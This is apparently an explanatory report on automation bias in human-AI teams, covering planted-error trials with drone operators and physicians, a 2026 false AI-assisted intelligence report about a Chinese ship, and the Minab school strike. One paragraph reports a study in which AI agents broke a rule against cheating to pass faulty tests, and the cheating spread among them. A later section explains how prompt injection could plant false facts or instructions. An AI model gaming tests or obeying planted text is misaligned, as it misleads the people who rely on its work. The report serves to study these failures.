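Student samples still have some value. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can stand in for operators in studies of workload. That finding may not extend to spotting a wrong step in a procedure, which depends much more on knowing the plant.

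Language models widen the gap between the evidence and the systems in use. In one reply, a chatbot can gather information, analyse it, recommend an action and specify how to do it. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established the classic effects in people trained for a limited task, whereas almost anyone can ask a chatbot about almost anything. It is not yet known whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes form under these conditions.

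### One wrong cue and eight people

A crew might ask several people in the hope of making up for one member's automation bias. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the machine gives all of them the same wrong answer.

Seventeen people, with an average age of 24, wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the ground from a simulated drone. A marker appeared over each object that came into view, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The participants knew that the AI was imperfect and that the decision was theirs. They had two and a half seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of the blocks simulated night by cutting the light by 50%, and the results below come from those harder blocks. The experimenters planted the wrong markers, so this was a test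 of deception, but a classifier error would have produced the same marker.

The researchers simulated the teams from recorded answers. They formed every possible team of two, four, six and eight from the 17 people, including 24,310 teams of eight, and worked out what each team would have decided about each object under various voting rules.

A majority vote of eight was right 99.0% of the time when the cues were correct, but only 42.7% of the time when they were wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

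| How the team decides | Accuracy, all trials | Accuracy, wrong cues only |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of two | 84.5% | 46.5% |
| Majority of eight | 89.4% | 42.7% |
| Eight votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Eight brain signals, ignoring the buttons | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Eight people, stated confidence plus brain signals | 93.3% | 63.2% |

The averages in the middle column hide the collapse because most of the cues were correct. The published accuracies also reveal how many were wrong. If w is the share of wrong cues, then for a majority of eight:

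89.35 = 99.00 × (1 − w) + 42.65 × w

This gives w of about 0.17, or about one wrong cue in six. If only one cue in 100 had been wrong and people had reacted the same way, the average would have been 98.4%, but the team would still have got most of the wrong-cue objects wrong. An organisation that judged the team by its average would see almost no sign of the problem.

Judging teams by the average can also favor changes that make them less accurate on wrong cues. Increasing team size from two people to eight raised the average by about five points but lowered accuracy on wrong cues by about four. Adding stated confidence to the brain signals gave the best average in the table but lower accuracy on wrong cues than the brain signals alone.

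Adding people did not help because voting amplifies the individual voters' tendency to be right or wrong. A two-person vote is about as accurate as its average member, since a coin toss settles every split. If eight people each have a 46.5% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right about 42% of the time, close to what the simulation found. If each has a 91.7% chance, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Extra voters help only when the typical voter is right more often than wrong, and the wrong cue affected everyone at once, pushing the typical voter's accuracy below 50%.

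When the cue was wrong, the best member of each eight-person team was still right 82.6% of the time on average. A typical team therefore had someone who usually saw through the error, but the others outvoted that person. Giving more weight to confident members helped only a little because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even people who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time when the cue was wrong.

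### What the brain signals add, and what the simulation leaves out

For the brain-signal method, participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on activity recorded around when the marker appeared. They combined the classifiers' outputs into a team decision, giving more weight to the more certain ones. Baker and colleagues report that the visual response still distinguished targets from non-targets in people who went on to press the wrong button. In their view, the cue misleads people later, when they decide, so an earlier signal can be unaffected.

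That would make the signal something like an independent check from within the checker's own brain. The method is far from ready for use by a crew. A score of 68.3% still means nearly one error in three, and each operator would need a classifier trained on objects whose identity is already known. It is also unclear whether the classifiers were scored partly on trials used to train them, which would inflate the result.

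The study's 11.7 million simulated decisions reuse a small set of actual answers. The night condition had about 150 trials, with one cue in six wrong, so there were roughly 25 objects with wrong cues. Seventeen people saw them, which gives a little over 400 actual answers to wrong cues. The simulated teams also overlap, since two teams of eight drawn from 17 people share almost four members on average. The very strong statistical results are therefore strong evidence about these 17 people and these objects, but much weaker evidence about operators in general.

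Live crews can also talk, which the simulation does not allow. Someone who doubts the marker could explain why and persuade the others, or could give in after hearing them agree with it. Baker and colleagues argue that the simulation suits operators who work far apart and never discuss a decision. That is fair, and two and a half seconds would leave little time for discussion anyway, but a crew with several minutes could behave quite differently. The participants also were not flying the drone and could not circle back for another look.

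### Experts who receive wrong advice

Most of that evidence comes from people new to the task, and experience might protect against bad advice. Direct evidence on military crews is scarce. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found in *Trusted Partners* that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI focused directly on trust in human-machine teams. Some of the best recent trials involve doctors, who, like intelligence analysts, combine incomplete reports into a judgement that others act on.

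*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

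Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The lower score is again an average, over three cases with good recommendations and three with bad ones. If the cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the whole raw gap came from the three cases with bad advice. The gap on those cases would then be about 23 points, and the second group's score on them would be about 62%.

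Some of this gap may not be automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, so the other group missed helpful answers as well as receiving harmful ones. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. But the physicians were free to ignore the chatbot, and their course had covered critical evaluation of its output, so the result is evidence against the idea that awareness of AI errors is enough to protect against them.

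The errors in this trial were also common, appearing in half of the cases. When errors are rare, people may relax and miss a larger share of them, but trials with only six cases can't measure that.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The usual advice for keeping a check independent is to form a view before seeing the machine's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared this order with the reverse among 70 US clinicians using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. Both groups could also see a summary of where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

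Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output before answering and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The order made no significant difference overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, clinicians scored about nine points higher when they saw the AI's output first.

This result is only weak evidence against deciding first, because the trial did not plant errors. The AI alone scored about 87%, better than unaided clinicians, so an order that makes people follow it more closely should raise their scores. Deciding first helps when the AI is wrong, and an average over mostly good advice would hide that benefit, as it did in the drone study. The trial was also designed to detect differences of about ten points and could have missed smaller ones. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps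 rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four.

Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians influenced the AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI sometimes followed the clinician's answer even when instructed to disregard it. An AI that agrees with a clinician who answered first may therefore be repeating the clinician's answer rather than independently confirming it.

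A simple remedy is to give the AI the case without the person's answer, record both views, and only then compare them. Among participants who followed the instructions, deciding before seeing the AI's answer added about a minute and a half to a case that otherwise took ten and a half. A hospital or an intelligence cell can usually spare that time, but a Patriot crew with one minute cannot. The method also assumes that the person can still reach a sound view unaided, which is less certain after long reliance on AI.

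### Showing how far to trust each answer

A display can instead show people which answers deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

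Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which cue caused the gain. The case-by-case light seems more likely, because a benchmark figure doesn't indicate which three of the six answers are bad. The overall score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from accepting good advice more readily.

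Using other models for the rating makes sense, because a model that is wrong may still report high confidence. But if the models share a mistake, the light turns green for a wrong answer and makes it more persuasive. Like the air traffic highlighting, a traffic light directs people's attention, and they may stop looking elsewhere.

Displays that show what the machine is doing have also had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped operators with automation of individual plant components. A further experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures. An AI agent that completes several steps by itself is more like the procedure automation, so a good status display may help its supervisor less than designers hope.

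### Practice with known errors

There is the least evidence on practice. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people by letting the automation fail first, although earlier research had found that such training changes how people respond. Neither trial could show whether the physicians' course helped, because everyone in both had taken similar training. Learning that chatbots make mistakes is also different from catching a mistake under time pressure.

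There is still a good practical case for training crews with planted errors. An instructor who plants errors in a simulator knows where they are, so can measure the share that the crew catches in every session. Average accuracy doesn't show this share, and a team can collect it without waiting for an accident. The exercises have to include false alarms and plausible wrong labels, which the Patriot crews' training before 2003 had neglected. They should also keep some errors rare, because people who expect one in every session will look harder than on an ordinary shift.

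### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

As teams hand more work to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, errors can also pass from one machine to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. The experiments tested AI agents rather than human crews, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.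 A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted, with 20% of agents cheating after a warning about an unmarked cheat and 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a human-machine team that uses such agents, rejecting bad work may not contain it if other agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

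## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the experiments, people knew that the wrong answers they received came from a machine. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and the people preparing the operation apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

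### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The error began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that this information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave it to a chatbot, which combined public material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions). The chatbot identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

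The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the US military. Commanders planned to intercept the ship, armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The operation was called off.

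Nobody has published how many people read the report, or how much time passed between the chatbot's answer and the cancellation. Events moved more slowly than on the Boeing 737 MAX, because people had to decide to circulate the report, plan an interception and launch aircraft. Each decision was a chance to stop, but all of them relied on the same identification of the cargo.

### Four unnamed sources

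CNN's account comes from four unnamed sources, but the most dramatic details come from fewer than four. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage where CNN explains who said what.

| Detail | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
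| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | None |

Many outlets repeated the story within two days, but they were all retelling CNN's article, so they don't independently confirm it. Some also changed details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN wrote that officials discovered this about the analyst's report. A newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted called the planned boarding a "military strike". It also said that a source told CNN such errors were not isolated across the intelligence community. If true, that matters more than this one incident, but the claim is second-hand and doesn't include the number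 of errors.

There is no official account to compare with CNN's. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the strike in Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that their letter relies on public reports and mentions only a "potential" AI hallucination (a false statement that a language model makes up). The letter therefore does not confirm CNN's account.

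The largest gap in CNN's account is why the officials looked again. They may always re-read the underlying intelligence before a boarding, or somebody may have noticed an odd phrase by chance. The second would be much more alarming, because in the first case the military had a working check that happened to come late.

It is unclear why the chatbot was wrong. It may have invented the identification, repeated a mistake in something it read, or misread an ambiguous entry, since industrial goods such as vacuum pumps have both ordinary and nuclear uses. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones, so knowing which kind it was might not do much to explain the error.

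### How a guess came to look like checked intelligence

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and what people or machines have done to it since. The ship report lost its provenance in two stages. First, the chatbot merged public and secret material into one conclusion, which made it harder to see which source supported which part. Then AI rewrote the conclusion as a standard report, so later readers could no longer see that a chatbot had reached it.

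Ynet writes that military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable. They have some reason to, because a commander cannot recheck every report, and before language models, a document with the right headings and phrasing was usually written by someone trained to weigh sources. Anyone can now produce the same headings and phrasing in seconds without weighing any sources, so the format is much weaker evidence that someone weighed them.

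Rewriting a chatbot's answer can also remove its doubt. Suppose a chatbot answers that some items on a manifest "could be consistent with" a nuclear programme. A request to make this sound like an intelligence report might produce "the vessel is carrying components of a nuclear programme", which later readers would take as fact. CNN's sources did not describe the chatbot's original wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether rewriting removed doubt from the ship report or the chatbot was overconfident from the start.

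A reader would also need to know why somebody asked about this ship, because the reason affects how likely a flag is to be right, and the finished report could look identical whatever the reason was. Suppose that one cargo ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons parts, and that a chatbot recognises 99% of such cargoes and wrongly flags one harmless cargo in 1,000. If analysts run 10,000 manifests through it, they get about one correct flag and ten false ones, so about 9% of flags are right. If they ask only about ships already under suspicion, and one in ten of those carries such parts, about 99% of flags are right.

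The surest way to check the claim was to inspect the cargo, but that meant sending armed Americans aboard a Chinese vessel in wartime, which could itself have started a fight. Any useful check therefore had to rely on documents and come before a boarding.

### What AI added to ordinary bad analysis

Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies military technology at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, points out that there were poor analysts before AI. In 1993 US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake to the 2026 one, about a similar kind of ship, without using a chatbot. They concluded that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched its containers in a Saudi port and found none.

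An analyst who sends out an identification without checking it has also failed at the job, whatever tool produced it. One near miss does not show that AI-assisted reports are worse than others, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were right or how often analysts working without AI make comparable mistakes.

Still, the chatbot probably made the mistake harder to catch. Combining a manifest, intercepted communications and public records might once have taken a cargo specialist, a signals analyst and a writer, any of whom could have asked what the others were relying on. One person with a chatbot can now do all of it. That saves time, but it also removes the colleagues who might have objected, so the raw intelligence and the finished report become more tightly coupled.

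Writing a report is itself a check on its claims. An analyst who has to write "the ship is carrying" and then name a source may notice that there isn't one, but loses that chance when AI does the drafting. Readers also lose a warning sign, because an analyst's carelessness used to show in the writing, and AI can now make a careless report look polished.

A flaw in a widely used model can affect the reports of everyone who asks it a similar question, whereas a poor analyst's mistakes affect only that analyst's reports. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give leading models to three million civilian and military personnel at all levels of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials argue that AI speeds up decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China. For now, different parts of the government use different tools, so they are less likely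 to all make the same error, but it is also harder to guard against errors with one set of rules.

### Planting text for a language model to read

No evidence so far suggests that anyone deceived the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, so the error counts as a failure rather than a deception. But judging from how such systems work, an adversary could in principle produce the same result on purpose.

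A language model that answers questions from documents receives the user's request and the documents as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell evidence from instructions. A deceiver who can get text into the documents can therefore plant a false statement that the model will take as fact. The deceiver can also plant an instruction, such as to leave something out or describe it as harmless, which the model may follow although the user never gave it. Security researchers call planted instructions prompt injection. *as pentagon races to deploy ai* (2026), an article on the military's use of AI, describes crafted inputs that override instructions, generate false information or make malicious material appear benign.

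Classification gives limited protection against planted information, because the system in this case reportedly drew on public web pages, which anyone can publish, as well as secret databases, which outsiders cannot easily alter. If the system blends a false public statement with genuine intercepts, readers may trust the whole answer as much as they would trust secret intelligence. One person can also post the same false claim on three websites, and a model may treat the repetition as corroboration.

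Forgers have long planted false text to deceive human analysts. A model reads far more material than an analyst does, and it can read text a person would never see, such as white words on a white background. Unlike a GPS spoofer, someone who plants text need not be near the target. But they have to guess what an analyst will ask and which documents the system will retrieve, so many attempts would fail. The false text also stays in the documents, where an investigator can find it later if someone recorded which documents the model used.

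Governments that use AI to track US ships face a similar danger. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that a week before CNN's story, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to help build software that tracks US naval positions from public information. That user was collecting information, but a navy targeted by such software could try to mislead it with false public data, and a government acting on the result might attack the wrong ship.

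### Keeping the source in view

The easiest remedy is to label the statements that came from AI. The label has to show whether AI helped with the wording, which is usually a minor matter, or supplied a fact such as the identity of the cargo, so that a commander knows exactly what to question. Readers will soon ignore a general notice of AI assistance if it appears on every report.

Even when labels show people which claims to check, they may not check them. The physicians in the Pakistani trial knew that their advice came from ChatGPT, yet those who received planted errors still did worse. A label can also disappear when somebody summarises the report for a superior, so writers need to put it in the sentence itself ("a chatbot identified the cargo as...") rather than in the margin.

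Linking each statement to its original source lets a doubtful reader check it. Anyone who opened the manifest entry could compare it with the claim about nuclear components. Finding that a claim had no source to link to would also be informative. The practical obstacle is secrecy, because many readers of a report may not have clearance for the intercepts behind it. A link can also establish only that a document contains certain words, and the step from "vacuum pump" to "weapons component" is a judgement that may not appear in any document. If the source is a planted web page, the link will not reveal that it was planted.

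A second analyst should check that judgement by working from the raw material, without seeing the first conclusion or using the same chatbot. Of the remedies here, this comes closest to an independent check, and it would probably have caught the error if the chatbot had invented the identification or misread the manifest. Planted text would be harder to catch, since both analysts might read it. The second analyst would need some evidence that the deceiver could not have written, such as a port's inspection record or the opinion of a specialist in such equipment. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also recommends checking against multiple sources in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, though this works only if the sources are separate.

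Having a second analyst recheck a report takes time, so an organisation has to choose which reports to recheck. If a command issued 1,000 AI-assisted reports a month and each took four hours to recheck, it would need about 25 full-time analysts for the work. If only 20 of those reports could lead to the use of force, rechecking just those would take 80 hours, or half of one analyst's month. The ship report was one that could lead to the use of force. When a boarding can wait a few hours, there is time for this kind of check.

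Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations follow different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon has principles requiring its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, but these do not tell an analyst what to do before sending a report. The lack of a standard matters most when a report passes from one organisation to another, as this one did. Officers preparing an operation in the Middle East had no obvious way to know whether or how a Special Operations Command analyst had checked a chatbot's answer.

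A common standard could build on existing rules. A 2015 directive told US intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and distinguish evidence from judgement. An analyst who applied it strictly would have had to present the chatbot's identification as an unconfirmed judgement. There seems to be no rule specific to AI, such as one that forbids launching an operation on an AI-derived claim until a named person has traced it to its source. Such a rule could fail if "verified" became just another heading in the standard format, because AI can fill that in as easily as the rest.

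In their letter, the senators set a higher standard, that no circulated intelligence product should contain AI-generated errors. No standard will achieve that, just as none has eliminated human errors. A more realistic aim is to catch errors before anyone takes irreversible action based on them, which would focus effort on the few reports that could start a conflict. The senators also object that the administration revoked National Security Memorandum 25, which had set rules for AI in national security work, and that the Pentagon's strategy treats such requirements as obstacles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced the strategy. Having a second analyst is valuable for reports like this one, even though it is easy to mistake for one of those barriers.

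Some errors will still get through. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng, who writes for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that China and the United States need mechanisms to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and that these need not involve sharing military models or sensitive data. In the Yinhe dispute, the two governments agreed to an inspection in port. That took weeks and caused lasting resentment in China, but it established what was in the containers without an armed boarding at sea.

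## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the speed of AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a southern town near the Strait of Hormuz, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship later in the war before anyone boarded it, but nobody caught an outdated database entry before this strike. The US military had planned that day's strikes with an AI-assisted system, and people still disagree about how far the system was to blame.

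### What happened and how many people died

According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff started calling parents to pick up their children early. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building at that point. Missiles or bombs then struck at least five buildings in the walled compound the school shared with a Revolutionary Guard base, and the school collapsed. It is still unclear how many hit the school itself.

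OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." The head of US Central Command (CENTCOM) testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

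Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has made the most careful count of the dead. It identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, Iran's state broadcaster put the toll at 155, which Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) breaks down into 73 boys, 47 girls and 35 adults.

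Earlier Iranian figures were higher. Authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for a total of 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults. The lower figures are more credible because Airwars has names to support its count and Iran had no obvious reason to reduce its own total. The number 168 had become a national symbol by then, and Iran's football team later wore it on pins at the World Cup.

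### How a school stayed on a list of military targets

The school building was once part of the Guard's naval base. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The school later had its own website, but the US military's target database still listed the building as a naval facility in 2026.

One analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Other people later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 government auditors pointed out long-standing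 deficiencies.

The old label therefore had a route into the strike plan that the analyst's note correcting it lacked. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the data, CENTCOM officers turned them into coordinates, and the coordinates went into the plan. Integrating the targeting system more closely with the database would only have delivered the wrong label faster, but linking the database to the analyst's tool might have prevented the strike.

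Several checks should have made up for the missing link. Officers are expected to compare older DIA data with newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report. An optional step called target vetting also tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

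Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a further human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who saw something odd would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but someone with only the old information would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Another safeguard is the Pentagon's "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and similar sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that was updating the list, told the Associated Press that it was well known to be out of date and that staff cuts stopped the update. Air Force Times reported that CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

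Cohen's sources also say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is right, the monitoring worked and people overrode it. However, a warning that an entry is old is much weaker than a warning that the building is a school. Nobody has published how many entries carried the same warning, but if hundreds did, it would not have made Minab stand out.

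### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, built by the technology company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that it puts drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Machine-learning classifiers search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user picks a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, time and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and move the details between them by hand.

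Maven also uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, but accounts differ on its role. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times reports that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because a system that ranks entries on an existing list could be described either way.

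The Minab compound was probably on such a list. Albergotti's sources say it would have been a "deliberate" target, which people select in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. No classifier had to recognise it, so the 2024 Pentagon data that critics often cite do little to explain this strike. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

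Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The Yeshiva World, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Pentagon officials say Maven does not independently select targets. Both could be true if Maven ranked the old entry and passed it to a person who approved it. In that case the recommendation would have added no evidence that the site was military, though a busy officer might have treated it as independent confirmation.

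### Old data or too much trust in AI

In March 2026, former military officials told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame because they had missed the school or failed to record it in the right database, although an internet search would have found it. The officials thought AI was unlikely to make such an error because it can take in much more information than an analyst. Gizmodo reported that officials who spoke to The New York Times also considered AI an "unlikely" cause.

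A different account appeared in September, when Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Its headline mentions only AI, but investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. A Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the same explanation. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

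The two accounts are compatible. The former officials were explaining where the false label came from, and everything published since supports their explanation. The review also covers why nobody noticed the error. Staff who believe software has already screened a list for stale entries have a reason not to screen it themselves. This kind of omission error is a form of automation bias. Some of Palantir's users thought its software was finding bad intelligence, but the company, if its reply is accurate, did not think that was its job.

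The evidence for overreliance is still limited, because the review is unpublished and every summary of it relies on unnamed officials who spoke to one news organisation. It is also hard to reconcile with CNN's account, because if the targeting software was warning some people about old data, it is odd that others were waiting for Maven to do so. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program, or reached commanders but not the staff below them. Neither account shows how much each cause contributed.

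### How much time each target received

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent much longer on each target, because many people can work at once and start days ahead. Nobody has published how many reviewers there were.

The illustrative table below assumes 20 reviewers. The number comes from an Army exercise in which, according to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

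| Illustrative workload for 20 reviewers | Average review time per target |
|---|---|
| 100 targets, one 12-hour shift each | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, one 12-hour shift each | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, two 12-hour shifts each | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, one 12-hour shift each, two people per target | 7 minutes from each person |

In 14 minutes a reviewer can read a summary, look at a picture and check a public map, but probably cannot get a new satellite image or find out who wrote an entry and why. At five minutes per site, 20 people could check 1,000 sites against a public map in a little over four hours. The time pressure was real, but it does not explain why nobody made this check.

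A thorough review of two hours per target would have taken the same 20 people 12.5 eight-hour days. The United States had kept its list for years and chose when to start the war, so in principle it could have done this work beforehand. However, hundreds of new locations reportedly joined the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post.

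A higher volume of strikes also produces more errors when the quality of review stays the same. Suppose one entry in 500 wrongly lists a civilian site and reviewers catch half of these. The military would hit a wrongly listed civilian site about once every ten days at 100 strikes a day, and about once a day at 1,000. At the higher rate, it would also carry out far more strikes from the same database before it understood the first mistake. By 11 March, the day NPR reported the preliminary finding on Minab, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cohen's sources say CENTCOM restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which might have helped commanders still ordering strikes to avoid similar errors.

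### Would a slower pace have saved the school?

CNN's sources provide the best evidence that it would. They say commanders skipped re-verification in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike. Analysts also ran out of time to update all the entries. Anyone who compared the old entry with a recent picture would probably have noticed the playground and the separate entrance.

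On the other hand, the wrong label had gone uncorrected through years of peace, when nobody was in a hurry. A US official told Cohen that the failures "went back years". Extra time would have helped only if people had used it to check something other than the database entry.

An older mistake also shows that a slow pace is not enough to prevent targeting errors. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By the US account, the CIA had identified the wrong building, and the databases meant to prevent such a strike still listed the embassy's old address. This was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign, so the error did not result from the agency having a long list of targets to work through.

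The school would therefore probably have survived a slower campaign if someone had acted on the warnings. Striking fewer targets a day would not necessarily have been enough by itself. A delay of a few hours might also have saved many of the children, because parents were already collecting them when the missiles arrived.

### The military's case for speed

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that coordinating targets across CENTCOM's region now took hours instead of weeks.

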